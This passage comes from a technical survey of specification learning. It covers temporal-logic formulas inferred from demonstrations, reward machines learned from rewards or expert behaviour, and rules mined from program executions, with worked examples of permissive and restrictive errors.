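The forest prior's failure in the first scenario is harder to explain, because the prior includes the true formula (a single chain is a kind of tree). It gives that formula a low probability, about one in 1.3 million at the published settings if all the threats and waypoints count. But the true formula has the maximum of 15 clauses, so 30 demonstrations favour it over any shorter formula by a factor of at least 2³⁰, or about a billion. An exact calculation would have favoured it over all the shorter formulas combined by at least 850 to 1. The method instead estimates the beliefs from 10,000 random samples, and perhaps those samples never reached the right formula.

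### Fork before spoon

Six participants gave 71 demonstrations of setting the dinner table while a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true formula has 12 clauses. One requires avoiding the centrepiece, eight require placing the eight pieces that the menu calls for, and three require placing the large plate before the small plate, the small plate before the bowl, and the large plate before the bowl.

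With the several-chains prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the forest prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had a thirteenth clause, which required the fork to be placed before the spoon. Nobody had asked for this order, and Shah and colleagues found on review that four of the demonstrations violated it.

Whether the scoring explains this depends on ε. Each of the 67 demonstrations that satisfy the clause doubles the clause's likelihood, so together they multiply it by 2⁶⁷. The published value of ε is 4 × log 2 × 37 ≈ 103, and the researchers say they chose it so that one violating demonstration would cancel four satisfying ones. There are at least three ways to apply that.

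| Interpretation of ε | Gain from 67 demonstrations | Loss from 4 | Net effect on the clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A violating demonstration has weight 103 | 2⁶⁷ | 2²¹ | favoured by 2⁴⁶ |
| Each violation cancels four of the clause's doublings | 2⁶⁷ | 2¹⁶ | favoured by 2⁵¹ |
| 103 is a logarithmic penalty, so the weight is e⁻¹⁰³ ≈ 2⁻¹⁴⁸ | 2⁶⁷ | 2⁶⁴⁰ | rejected by 2⁵⁷³ |

In the last row, each violating demonstration has weight 2¹² under the true formula and 2⁻¹⁴⁸ under the longer one, which is lower by a factor of 2¹⁶⁰. This row probably reflects the intended interpretation, because 148 is exactly four times the maximum of 37 clauses, and because the likelihood that ignores complexity uses 1 − ε as a probability, which would be negative if ε were 103.

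None of the three explains the result. The likelihood is the same for both priors, and the priors barely differ on this clause. At the published settings, adding it lowers a formula's prior by a factor of 10 under the forest prior and about 2.6 under several chains. The method should therefore have kept the clause under both priors or rejected it under both. Shah and colleagues attribute the extra orderings to the forest prior favoring longer chains. At the published settings, however, the forest prior produces an average of about 3 orderings for eight pieces, while the several-chains prior produces about 11. Sampling is again a plausible cause, since the forest prior allows about 2.4 billion formulas and the method draws 10,000 samples.

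If so, the scoring was strict enough to reject the false clause and the search didn't find the better formula. But with scoring this strict, a single lapse can make the learner drop a rule. If one participant brushes the centrepiece once, or the tracking system wrongly records that they did, then under the logarithmic interpretation the 70 clean demonstrations favour the centrepiece rule by a factor of 2⁷⁰ and the lapse counts against it by a factor of 2¹⁵⁹. Under the first interpretation, the learner would keep the rule despite as many as 13 lapses, but it would also turn a habit with a few exceptions into a rule.

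### Can an extra ordering do harm?

Shah and colleagues classify an inferred ordering as "incorrect" only if it reverses a true one. They call other unneeded orderings "extra" and say that these over-constrain the task but "do not induce incorrect behaviors". This is true for a robot that plans with the formula, as long as the formula also contains every true clause and the robot can satisfy the whole formula. For example, a robot that always places the fork first still sets the table correctly, even if the task doesn't require that order.

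A monitor that judges people by the same formula would raise false alarms. It would have rejected four of the 71 demonstrations, all of which were acceptable. When all eight pieces must be placed, the true rules allow 6,720 placement orders, and the fork rule forbids exactly half of them.

An extra ordering can also make a task impossible. In the waypoint domain, suppose a one-way door leads from waypoint 2 to waypoint 1, and the agent starts on the side of waypoint 2. The agent can visit 2 and then 1, but if the learner has added the rule that 1 must come first, no path satisfies the formula.

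The "until" in an ordering clause can have the same effect, because it makes the first subtask compulsory. On a grid with no drying tile, even a dry robot beside a charger can't satisfy "don't recharge until you have visited a drying tile".

### What a similarity score hides

Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the inferred and true specifications. They measure similarity with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of clauses the two formulas share by the number that appear in either. Every clause counts equally, so very different errors in the dinner-table task get almost the same score.

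| Inferred formula | Similarity | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds "fork before spoon" | 12/13 ≈ 0.92 | rejects half of the acceptable orders |
| Omits "avoid the centrepiece" | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 | accepts a robot that knocks the centrepiece over |
| Omits "place the mug" | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 | accepts a table without a mug |
| Omits "place the large plate" | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 | none, because the plate's ordering clauses already require it |

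The researchers also report the highest similarity to the true formula among the five most probable formulas. This shows that the learner came close, but a user who doesn't know the true formula can't tell which of the five is best. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) avoids the choice by planning with the whole belief over formulas, but this still depends on the belief including the intended formula.

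In their third test, nobody knew the true formula. The researchers simulated 24 air-combat exercises, and an expert judged whether each had met three objectives. The most probable formulas fitted to all 24 exercises agreed closely with the expert, with F1 scores of 0.96, 0.92 and 0.96 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But the formula for the objective "lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft" also requires the mission to release its weapons and shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. The researchers acknowledge that the objective requires neither, and that the formula includes them because they often accompanied success. The formula also forbids losing either strike aircraft, although losing one of the 18 friendly aircraft is a loss of less than 6%.

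Shah and colleagues also tested formulas learned only from successful missions, which directly measures permissive errors. The formula wrongly accepted 37% of the failed missions for two of the three objectives and none for the third.

### Testing the template itself

Jewson describes sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes the model slightly and checks whether the conclusions change. Cuellar and colleagues did this with the template in their box-packing study. A looser template, which allowed more combinations of spatial relations, gave the same specifications for all 35 participants, though the learner had to check about 470,000 formulas instead of 49,000 and took 61 seconds instead of 4. This is good evidence that the original template wasn't distorting the results by excluding the combinations the looser one added.

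Cuellar and colleagues also tried a narrower template that bans clauses about one class of objects lying north or south of another. The resulting specifications overlapped the originals by 76% on average. They present this restriction as a way for an operator to exclude unwanted rules, but it can also exclude wanted ones. One of the patterns participants had been shown was "blue objects are north of red objects", and the original template had recovered it from every participant. The narrower template can't express that pattern, but the learner still returned a specification for every participant.

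Assumptions about the demonstrator cause similar problems in reward learning, where theoretical work summarised in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) shows that an incorrect model of how people act almost always produces an incorrect reward. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot look for gaps in the demonstrations. It treats a feature that varies little between demonstrations as well specified and one that varies widely as underspecified, and it asks for new demonstrations of the latter. In the dinner table task, this method would probably have missed the fork rule, because 67 of 71 demonstrations agreed with it. The method also can't detect that a feature is underspecified if the feature is missing from the robot's vocabulary, because its variation isn't recorded.

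## Learning reward machines

Algorithms that learn reward machines usually need no template. They fix the propositions and a maximum number of states, then search all the machines within those limits. Their data also differ from the recordings in the earlier sections. Some algorithms use the rewards that an agent collects while it explores, and others use only the behaviour of an agent that already performs the task well.

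### A machine for a mine

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes an agent that must pick up equipment, collect gold or platinum, and take it to a market without stepping on a trap. The reward machine for this task has four working states and an end state.

| Current state | On equipment | On platinum | On gold | On market | On trap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
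| No equipment (start) | Equipped | no change | no change | no change | ends, reward 0 |
| Equipped | no change | Has platinum | Has gold | no change | ends, reward 0 |
| Has platinum | no change | no change | no change | ends, reward 1.1 | ends, reward 0 |
| Has gold | no change | no change | no change | ends, reward 1 | ends, reward 0 |

All other steps earn 0. On the trace *plain, equipment, platinum, market*, the plain tile changes nothing, the equipment moves the machine to "equipped", the platinum moves it to "has platinum", and the market ends the episode with a reward of 1.1. An agent that reaches platinum, then equipment, then the market earns nothing, because platinum has no effect in the start state.

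### Learning from rewards

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, infer the machine while the agent is learning to act. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The agent explores, using the current machine as its memory. It keeps a separate set of action values for each machine state.
2. After each episode, the algorithm compares the rewards the agent received with those the machine predicts for the same labels.
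3. If they differ, the algorithm stores the trace as a counterexample and looks for a smallest machine that fits all the stored traces. A SAT solver tries machines with one state, then two, and so on.

In the mine, the loop could run like this:

| New counterexample, up to the mispredicted reward | Reward at the market | Smallest machine that fits all counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none yet | | one state, and nothing pays |
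| *equipment, gold, market* | 1 | one state, and the market always pays |
| *market* | 0 | two states, and the market pays after equipment |
| *equipment, market* | 0 | two states, and the market pays after gold |
| *gold, market* | 0 | three states, and the market pays after equipment and then gold |

The three machines in the middle rows are too permissive, because they reward trips that should earn nothing. Exploration is good at exposing such errors, since the agent tries the trips that the machine wrongly rewards and receives nothing. It is slower to expose restrictive errors, where the machine misses a way to earn a reward, because the agent has no reason to try that way and the learner has to wait for a random success. Successful demonstrations can expose only restrictive errors.

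Xu and colleagues prove that the loop almost surely ends with a machine that agrees with the true one on every label sequence the environment can produce. The proof requires episodes of at least 2ᵐ⁺¹(n + 1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of states in the environment and n the number in the true machine. For a 4-by-4 grid and a four-state machine, that is 655,359 steps. In their experiments, they used episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps and replaced the exact search with a faster one that doesn't guarantee a smallest machine. In a test where a car had to obey right-of-way rules, the agent still found an optimal policy within 100,000 training steps, while two methods without a reward machine received almost no reward in up to two million steps.

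Finding a smallest machine is NP-complete, so later work tries to reduce the search. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) merges the traces into a prefix tree, in which traces share a branch for as long as their labels agree. The traces *b*, *a a* and *a b* have eight positions in total, counting the start of each, but their tree has only five nodes. The solver then assigns one machine state to each node. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead direct the agent's exploration so that it tries to produce a particular label sequence when the learner needs the reward for it.

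### Rewards that vary

These methods assume that the same sequence of labels always produces the same rewards. If prices fluctuate, two platinum deliveries with identical label sequences might earn 1.05 and 1.12. No reward machine fits both, because a machine outputs only one reward at each step of a given sequence. If the second trip included an extra plain step, a machine could fit both, but only by using an extra state to record that step, as if the step had raised the price. Each new route can add another false distinction. When Corazza and colleagues added price noise to the mine, the 2019 algorithm inferred larger and larger machines until it timed out.

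Their stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution at each transition instead of a number. The learner must be given a bound ε on how far a reward can be from the middle of its range. The solver looks for the smallest machine in which every transition has a mean within ε of every reward observed there. With ε = 0.1, any mean from 1.02 to 1.15 covers both deliveries, so one transition is enough. When a new reward doesn't fit, the algorithm first tries to shift the means and changes the machine's structure only if that fails. It then moves each mean to the midpoint of the highest and lowest rewards seen, here 1.085.

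Corazza and colleagues compared the new method with a baseline that replays each surprising trajectory, or counterexample, several times and averages the rewards. In the mine task, the new method reached an optimal policy sooner than the baseline did with 20 replays per counterexample. In a farming task, where the agent had to plant, water, harvest and sell, the same trajectory seldom recurred, so the baseline stalled before it could collect the five repetitions it needed. The new method learned an optimal policy. Without noise, all the methods did equally well.

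The method converges to the correct expected rewards only if any two rewards whose ranges fit together in an interval of width 2ε have the same mean. Otherwise, it can treat a real difference as noise. Corazza and colleagues expect many practical tasks to meet this condition. However, the noisiest reward determines ε for the whole machine. Suppose a robot on the coloured grid receives exactly 1 for recharging dry, exactly 0 for recharging wet, and anywhere from 2 to 3 for a delivery. The deliveries set ε to 0.5. A mean of 0.5 is then within ε of both recharging rewards, so the smallest machine doesn't record whether the robot is wet. It therefore omits the drying rule, however many more episodes are added.

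### Labels that are unreliable

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* addresses the case where labels are uncertain but outcomes are known. Its method, Prob-IRM, samples possible traces from each noisy recording and gives each trace a penalty, which is added for any machine that predicts the wrong outcome for that trace. The learner minimises the length of the machine's description plus the total penalty. The penalty is larger for traces that are sampled often and for traces with rarer kinds of outcome. Without the adjustment for rare outcomes, the first machines learned in the coffee task captured only the rule about avoiding decorations, because an agent moving at random breaks a decoration more often than it delivers coffee.

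The agent can't be certain which state the machine is in, so it keeps a probability for each state. The learner refits the machine if the probabilities it gave to the episodes' actual outcomes fall below the equivalent of about 55% on average.

The researchers tested Prob-IRM on three tasks in the office grid and three in which the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. They varied the reliability of the sensor for the first required event, so that its detections were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time.

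| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Prob-IRM | Close to a correct hand-written machine, except when visiting four locations in order at 80% |
| An earlier learner that assumes correct labels | Good on five of the six tasks without noise, much worse with noise |
| A recurrent neural network with no machine | Failed the office tasks at every noise level and solved two of the three ball tasks slowly |

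These results measure the reward the agents earned, not whether the machines were correct. When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with a learned machine outperformed agents with the correct one. The correct machine allows the robot to finish in a single step if the coffee and the office are in the same place. Small false probabilities of this accumulated during an episode and could end it too early. The learned machine was better suited to the noisy sensors, but that doesn't make it a more accurate description of the task.

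Penalties also let the learner treat real successes as noise. In an example from the paper, an agent succeeds by reaching either A or B. The learner minimizes a score in which each edge of the machine adds 6 and the penalties for ignoring every trace sum to 10. After one success at each place, a machine that accepts only A scores 6 + 5 = 11, while the correct machine scores 12, so the learner keeps the overly restrictive one. After another success at B, accepting only A scores about 13 and accepting only B about 9, so the learner switches to B. It could alternate forever, although the hundredth switch would take about 500 million new traces, and the researchers consider this unlikely in practice. A larger total penalty makes it harder to ignore traces, and they used 3,200 by default. With totals of 100 and 200, the machines learned for a task with coffee and mail were too small to solve it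 reliably.

### Successes along a single path

An agent that follows a good reward machine repeats nearly optimal routes, so it may collect successes along only one path. Those traces leave out the dead ends, unfinished attempts and other ways to succeed, which the learner needs to infer the machine's intermediate states. The 2019 algorithm avoids this problem because it must fit every counterexample it has stored. Prob-IRM can learn a machine that doesn't fit the early failures, because rare traces resemble sensor errors and the penalty for not fitting them is small.

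To prevent this, Prob-IRM generates extra traces from its current machine. If the machine accepts *coffee, office*, the method also generates *coffee* and *office* on their own and labels each with the outcome the machine predicts, in this case "incomplete". These traces have a quarter of the weight of observed ones. On the hardest ball task, with 80% sensors, they made learning substantially faster. But because their labels come from the current machine, they preserve its errors as well as what it has right. They also can't add a route to success that the machine doesn't already contain.

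### Learning from an expert's behaviour

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) considers a learner that knows the environment and its labels and observes how an expert acts, but sees no rewards. The expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so it prefers better actions but has some chance of taking any action.

In one example, the expert patrols four rooms on a 4-by-4 grid in the order A, B, C, D. From the same cell in room B, it heads for A if it started there, but for C if it came from A. The prefix tree policy records such behaviour by giving the probability of each action for every cell and every label history that can lead there.

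If the expert's policy differs in the same cell after two histories, the learner infers that the machine must be in different states after those histories, because nothing else about the situation has changed. The learner encodes each possible transition as a true-or-false variable. A SAT solver then searches for a machine in which every state has exactly one successor for each label and every such pair of histories ends in different states. The learner starts with one state and adds more until the solver finds a solution. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal.

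With histories of up to six labels, the patrol task produced 168,341 pairs. Assuming that repeating a label never changes the machine's state reduced the number of pairs to 7,264 and the solver's time from 7 seconds to less than one. Either way, the solver found six solutions, all of them the true machine with its three non-starting states renamed.

They also prove that histories of length |S| × u² are always enough, where |S| is the number of cells and u is the maximum number of machine states. If the true machine and the learned one run side by side, there are at most |S| × u² combinations of a cell and two machine states, so any longer history repeats a combination. Removing the steps between the repeats gives a shorter history with the same ending, and any disagreement between the machines would already appear there. For the patrol, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256 steps. The proof shows that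 finite evidence can be enough, although nobody could record an expert's behaviour after every history of that length.

Even complete evidence identifies the reward machine only up to policy equivalence. Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if optimal behaviour under each gives the same prefix tree policy. In one example, a robot must stack blocks in arrangement a and then b without passing through a forbidden arrangement, d. Success gives a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through d gives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases, no later action affects the reward, so the expert acts at random from then on. The true machine has four states, but the smallest machine that fits the evidence has three, because it uses the same state for success and failure. The rewards for entering that state can still differ, but someone who took the state to mean "task completed"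 would also accept runs that broke the rule.

### When the labels are unknown too

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes the labels as well. The learner receives only the cells the expert passed through and how the expert acts after each path. Extra variables in the solver assign a label to each cell, and the solver looks for a labelling function and a machine that together explain the behaviour. The same bound on path length applies.

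A robot in a simulated warehouse had to travel repeatedly between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. The solver recovered the correct reward machine from the expert's policy on paths of up to nine steps, and it correctly sorted the cells into pickup, drop-off, danger and everything else. The labels it returns have no names, so a person would still have to work out which one means danger.

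Unlike the clustering method of Baert and colleagues, this method can learn a label for places the expert avoids, because it assumes access to the expert's behaviour after every possible path, including paths through the dangerous cells. A careful human demonstrator would not enter those cells, so their demonstrations would not show what they do afterwards.

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length. In the patrol task, paths of up to nine steps gave 414 million pairs that the solver had to separate, which took up about 25 gigabytes. The researchers therefore start with shorter paths and then choose which paths to query. The algorithm samples the remaining candidate machines and looks for two paths to the same cell that about half of the sampled machines put in the same state and half put in different states. It then queries the expert's policy after each path. If the actions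 differ, every candidate that put both paths in the same state is wrong. If the actions are the same, the query eliminates nothing, because two different machine states can lead to the same behaviour.

In the patrol task, paths of up to six steps left 1,152 candidates. The algorithm could then make up to 250 queries for each additional step. By 13 steps, only the true solution and its renamings remained in 29 of 30 trials, while randomly chosen queries left an average of 378 candidates. The procedure took about an hour, half as long as using every path of up to nine steps. Shehab and colleagues present the method as a foundation for later work, not a complete practical method. It requires a small, discrete environment and access to the expert's behaviour even after paths the expert would rarely take.

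### Reusing a learned machine

The guarantees for both kinds of learning apply only to the environment that produced the evidence. In the car test of Xu and colleagues, a typical run ended with a machine that differed from the true one but agreed with it on every attainable label sequence. The difference can matter when someone uses the machine in another environment.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of a building in which a robot can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. The intended task is to get coffee and then go to the office. A smaller reward machine that rewards any arrival at the office gives the same reward on every possible trace in this building, so both reward machines lead to the same optimal behaviour. A learner biased toward small reward machines returns the smaller one.

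Suppose someone uses the learned reward machine in a second building, where the office is three steps from the start and the coffee machine is three steps in the opposite direction. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Machine | Value of fetching coffee first (9 steps) | Value of going straight to the office (3 steps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee, then office | 0.39 | 0 |
| Office | 0.39 | 0.73 |

With the shorter machine, the robot arrives without coffee. More episodes in the first building wouldn't have prevented this, because the trace *office* can't occur there. The paper discusses other researchers' remedy, which generates traces that the candidate machine accepts but the environment can't produce, and treats them as unacceptable. This would restore the coffee requirement. But if the user only wanted the robot in the office, and the coffee machine happened to be on the way, the evidence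 would be identical and the remedy would make the machine too restrictive. Only a person's answer or evidence from a different building could show which task the user intended.

A learned reward machine can omit forbidden events in the same way. In the mine, a trap ends the episode with no reward, so no trace continues past one. A machine in which traps have no effect therefore predicts every reward correctly. In a mine where traps damage the robot without stopping it, that machine would give full reward for a delivery even if the robot had crossed a trap. Prob-IRM avoids this error because it learns from outcomes that mark dead ends explicitly.

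A reward machine that predicts every reward correctly in one environment will remain correct when reused in any environment that allows no new label sequences, such as the same building with one door locked. It may fail if a new door is opened, because this can create label sequences that the machine did not have to fit during learning.

This doesn't extend to machines learned only from behaviour, whose rewards may be wrong even on familiar sequences. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each eight-step round of a patrol, and the learned machine has the right states but subtracts 1 from the reward at every step. If the patrol never ends and the discount factor is 0.9, the subtraction lowers the value of every option by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The robot therefore behaves the same under both machines, which makes them policy-equivalent. Then someone adds an exit beside the robot that ends the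 task. Under the true machine, patrolling forever is worth about 0.84 and leaving is worth 0, so a robot that maximises discounted reward stays. Under the learned machine, patrolling is worth about −9.2 and leaving is worth at least −1, so the robot abandons the patrol.

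## Mining rules from program executions

Specification mining is the attempt to recover the rules for using an interface from recordings of programs that call it. Ordinary programs provide no rewards and no expert policy to query, but their executions are easy to record, and thousands of programs call the same interfaces. Ammons and colleagues introduced specification mining in 2002, on the premise that common behaviour is usually correct.

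### From recorded calls to an automaton

Their method has four steps:

1. A tracer records every call that a program makes to the interface, with its arguments and result. For a network server, the trace might show that `socket` returned 7, that the program called `bind` and `listen` on 7, and that `accept` on 7 returned 8.
2. An extractor picks out small groups of related calls, which the researchers call scenarios. Two calls are related if one uses an object that the other created or changed. An expert lists, once for each interface, which calls do this. The extractor replaces values such as 7 and 8 with names such as x and y, so that similar scenarios from different runs look the same.
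3. A learner builds a probabilistic automaton, in which each transition has a weight for how often the scenarios use it. It merges states with similar continuations, so scenarios with two, three and five reads can become a loop that allows any number.
4. A pruning step deletes the transitions that runs seldom take and drops the weights, which leaves an ordinary automaton.

A person then inspects the automaton, and a verification tool can check programs against it, even on paths that nobody recorded. In the socket example, a rule mined from the correct runs would let a checker find the rare `return` that leaves the socket open.

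To decide which transitions to prune, the tool estimates how likely a run is to take each one. Raw counts are a poor basis for pruning because a handful of runs can use a loop thousands of times. In one example from the paper, the first and last transitions have a weight of 5, even though every run must take them, while some transitions in between have a weight of 10,000.

### When common behaviour is wrong

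If most programmers make the same mistake, the miner infers it as a rule. Suppose 95 of 100 scenarios come from programmers who copied the same snippet of code, which never closes the listening socket. The transition for closing it then has a probability of 5%, so a cut-off of 10% removes it. The mined automaton accepts the 95 scenarios that leave the socket open and rejects the five that close it.

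Pruning can also forbid a correct but unusual use. Ammons and colleagues found an example in their experiment on copy and paste in the X11 windowing system. The system's manual requires a program that claims ownership of the current selection to pass on the time of the event that triggered the claim. Three programs broke this rule harmlessly because they used the selection mechanism for their own communication protocol. The mined automaton rejected them, as the manual's rule would, and the researchers suggest clarifying the manual.

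The same experiment shows how much the premise depends on clean data. When the miner received the traces of all the programs, it didn't find the rule, because there were few traces and several violated the rule. The researchers then added programs one at a time. They mined an automaton from the first trace and checked each later trace against the current automaton. An expert examined every rejected trace, and those the expert judged correct joined the training data.

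The automaton accepted four of the 15 programs checked this way and rejected 11. Of those 11, two had bugs, three were the harmless exceptions, and six were correct programs that the automaton was still too narrow to accept. The final automaton matched the manual's rule closely, but only after an expert had decided which of the rejected traces to trust.

The expert also pruned the final automaton by hand, without seeing the tool's results, and kept 12 of its 27 states. The expert kept a state with a likelihood of 5% but deleted one with a likelihood of 20%, so no likelihood cut-off could reproduce the expert's choices.

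### How many mined rules are wrong

Many later miners look for large numbers of small rules of the form "a call to a must be followed by a call to b", such as opening and then closing a file. Such pairs are easy to find by accident, since one `print` often follows another. *Specification Mining With Few False Positives* (Le Goues and Weimer, 2009) reports that existing miners had false positive rates of 90–99%, so at least nine in ten proposed rules were not real requirements.

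They blamed the practice of treating all code as equally good evidence. Their miner gives more weight to code that is readable, has changed little, and probably runs often. It gives less weight to duplicated code, because ten copies of a fragment reflect only one programmer's decision. They set the importance of each factor with a regression fitted to rules that people had already classified as real or false. The estimated frequency of execution mattered most. Whether the last person to edit a line was a major contributor to the project made no detectable difference.

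The researchers compared two versions of their miner with two earlier miners on seven Java programs and judged each proposed rule by hand. They designed the balanced version to find many real rules while avoiding false ones, and the strict version only to avoid false ones.

| Miner | Real rules | False rules | False positive rate | Violations of the real rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier miner, based on how often calls occur together | 13 | 2,508 | 99% | 50 |
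| Earlier miner that also uses error-handling code | 68 | 567 | 89% | 426 |
| Trust-weighted, balanced | 49 | 107 | 69% | 740 |
| Trust-weighted, strict | 20 | 1 | 5% | 265 |

The strict version's 5% false positive rate is a rough estimate because it comes from one false rule out of 21. The strict version also found fewer than a third as many real rules as the better of the earlier miners. Removing untrustworthy code didn't help much on its own. When that earlier miner was run on only the most trustworthy quarter of its traces, its false positive rate fell from 90% to 89%.

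### False alarms in practice

A slightly wrong rule can raise hundreds of alarms, but a wrong rule does a developer little harm if no program ever breaks it. Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues therefore counted alarms rather than rules in *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*. They ran the tests of 200 open-source Java projects while monitoring 182 rules that other researchers had written by hand from the Java documentation and 17 that a miner had produced. They counted repeated violations of one rule at the same line of code as one. Usually two reviewers decided whether each violation was a bug, and the team sent the bugs to the projects' developers with proposed fixes.

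| | Hand-written rules | Mined rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| Too hard to classify | 12 | 10 |
| False alarms as a share of classified violations | 82.81% | 97.89% |

The developers accepted 76 of the 95 distinct bugs reported to them and rejected three, so most of the alarms that the reviewers called bugs were real bugs. The rate for hand-written rules makes them look better than they are, though, because the team had excluded 21 rules that were broken or useless for finding bugs and that caused most of the violations. When the researchers repeated the study on 18 larger projects without those rules, 85.95% of the violations were false alarms.

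Mining can't be the only cause of the false alarms, because rules that people wrote from the official documentation also raised many. One is the textbook rule that a program stepping through a collection with a Java iterator should call `hasNext`, to check that an item remains, before it calls `next`. This rule raised 150 false alarms and found four bugs. A program that has just put an item in a list can safely skip the check. The reviewers also counted alarms about untidy but harmless code as false, and a maintainer with stricter standards would have counted some of them as correct.

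### Bugs that raise no alarm

A false alarm is a restrictive error. A permissive error raises no alarm, so the bug it misses does not affect the false-alarm rate. The invented figures below are for 1,000 server runs, 50 of which leave the listening socket open.

| Rule | Leaks caught | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Leaks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close the socket within ten calls of the last connection | 50 | 150 | 75% | 0 |
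| Close the socket if no client ever connected | 2 | 0 | 0% | 48 |
| Call `bind` before `listen` | 0 | 0 | undefined | 50 |

The second rule has a clearly lower false-alarm rate than the first, but it misses nearly all the leaks. A miner can lower its false-alarm rate in the same way, by proposing only its safest rules. Counting the missed bugs requires an independent list of bugs or a specification that people already trust, and projects that resort to mining seldom have either.

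### Breaking the program to test a rule

*Testing Mined Specifications* (Gabel and Su, 2012) describes a tool that checks whether a program needs a mined rule. The tool changes the program so that it breaks the rule, then runs the program's tests. If the tests still pass, the tool rejects the rule because the program didn't need it.

To break the rule "call a before b", the tool intercepts the call to a, stores it with its arguments, and makes the call only after b has run. If the program needs a's result in the meantime, the tool substitutes the value of a nearby variable of the right type. It uses the shortest delay that breaks the rule, to disturb the rest of the program as little as possible.

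| Mined rule | What happened when the tool broke it | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reset a compiler test before executing it | The program crashed | likely true |
| Set a file's "archive" attribute before its "symbolic link" attribute | The tests passed | false |
| Call `loadThis` before `invokeConstructor` when generating Java bytecode | The program kept running but produced invalid bytecode, and a much later test failed | likely true |

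Gabel and Su tested 7,848 rules mined from ten Java programs by changing the programs to break each rule. For 4,303 rules, or 55%, the changed programs passed their tests. The tool classified 737 rules as likely true, and for 476 of these the program ran past both calls and only failed a test later. The tool couldn't properly test the other 2,808 rules. It couldn't break 963, and for 1,845 the program crashed before it reached the second call. The tool classifies both groups as likely false, which is debatable for the second, since a crash could also mean that the first call was essential. Gabel and Su say they are less confident about that group.

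The tool's verdicts depend on whether the tests detect the damage caused by breaking a rule. In the search engine Lucene, delaying a "commit" until after the index had closed corrupted the index without any crash. Lucene's tests detected the damage, so the tool kept the rule. If the tests had not checked the index afterwards, the tool would have rejected a true rule and left the specification too permissive. Gabel and Su checked 25 of the rejected rules by hand and found no such mistakes. But a sample that small can't exclude an error rate of 11% at the usual 95% confidence level, and at that rate the tool would have rejected more than 450 true rules.

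The method can also keep a rule that is too restrictive. Gabel and Su's example is a rule that a program must check a list's size before reading from it. If every list in the program might be empty, breaking the rule always causes a failure, so the tool keeps it. In another program, where some lists always have items, those lists don't need the check.

### Generating tests that look for counterexamples

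In *Adversarial Specification Mining*, Kang and Lo (2020) look for new ways to use the program without altering it. Their tool, DICE, first collects every rule about two calls that fits one of six templates and holds in all traces from a set of existing tests. It then tries to violate each rule by generating new tests.

Take a data structure with the methods `add`, `addAll` and `isEmpty`. If the existing tests only ever insert items with `add`, the miner will find the false rule that `isEmpty` can return "false" only after a successful `add`. DICE gives each new test a cost, according to how close it comes to breaking the rule:

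| What the test's trace contains | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Neither of the two events in the rule | 1 |
| At least one of the events, without obeying or breaking the rule | 0.66 |
| Both events, in the order the rule requires | 0.33 |
| A violation of the rule | 0 |

The search keeps the tests that score best, changes them at random, and repeats. A test that obeys the rule scores well because it may be only one change away from a violation. Here, replacing `add` with `addAll` breaks the rule, because `isEmpty` then returns "false" although the program never called `add`.

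The counterexample loop of Roy and colleagues also added traces that nobody had judged. DICE runs the program, so its traces can at least occur, but they may still be misuses. DICE therefore stops reading a trace at the first exception and discards tests that leave files or sockets open. Any misuse that neither throws an exception nor leaves a file or socket open will count as legitimate and can eliminate a true rule. The late commit in Lucene, which silently corrupts the index, is the kind of misuse that DICE would miss.

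Kang and Lo tested the search on three Java classes for which experts had already marked every possible two-call rule as true or false. Of the 1,865 false rules, DICE refuted 1,740, or 93%, while the standard test generator it builds on refuted 1,308. That left 125 false rules. The experts had marked only 133 rules as true, so even if all of those survived, nearly half of the remaining rules would be false.

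DICE also builds an automaton from the old and new traces. The researchers measured the precision and recall of its automata for 11 classes against reference automata. Together, these metrics capture errors in both directions, unlike a false-alarm rate. Precision is the share of the inferred automaton's traces that the reference accepts, so it falls when the inferred automaton is too permissive. Recall is the share of the reference's traces that the inferred automaton accepts, so it falls when the inferred automaton is too restrictive.

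| Method | Average precision | Average recall | Average F-measure (combines the two) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSM, an earlier miner | 77.3% | 67.3% | 68.4% |
| DICE's automaton learner with the standard test generator | 90.4% | 81.9% | 84.1% |
| DICE | 87.8% | 88.3% | 87.8% |

Most of the improvement over DSM comes from the new automaton learner. The search for counterexamples adds less than four points to the F-measure, mainly by making the automata less restrictive. On `ArrayList`, the hardest of the 11 classes, DICE reached only 31% precision and 27% recall.

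### Language models that follow faulty code

Language models can now write a specification from a program's code, without any recordings. If the code is the only input, this relies on the assumption that this particular program is correct, which is an even stronger premise than the one from 2002. Adding a written requirement should remove the need for that assumption. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested whether it does.

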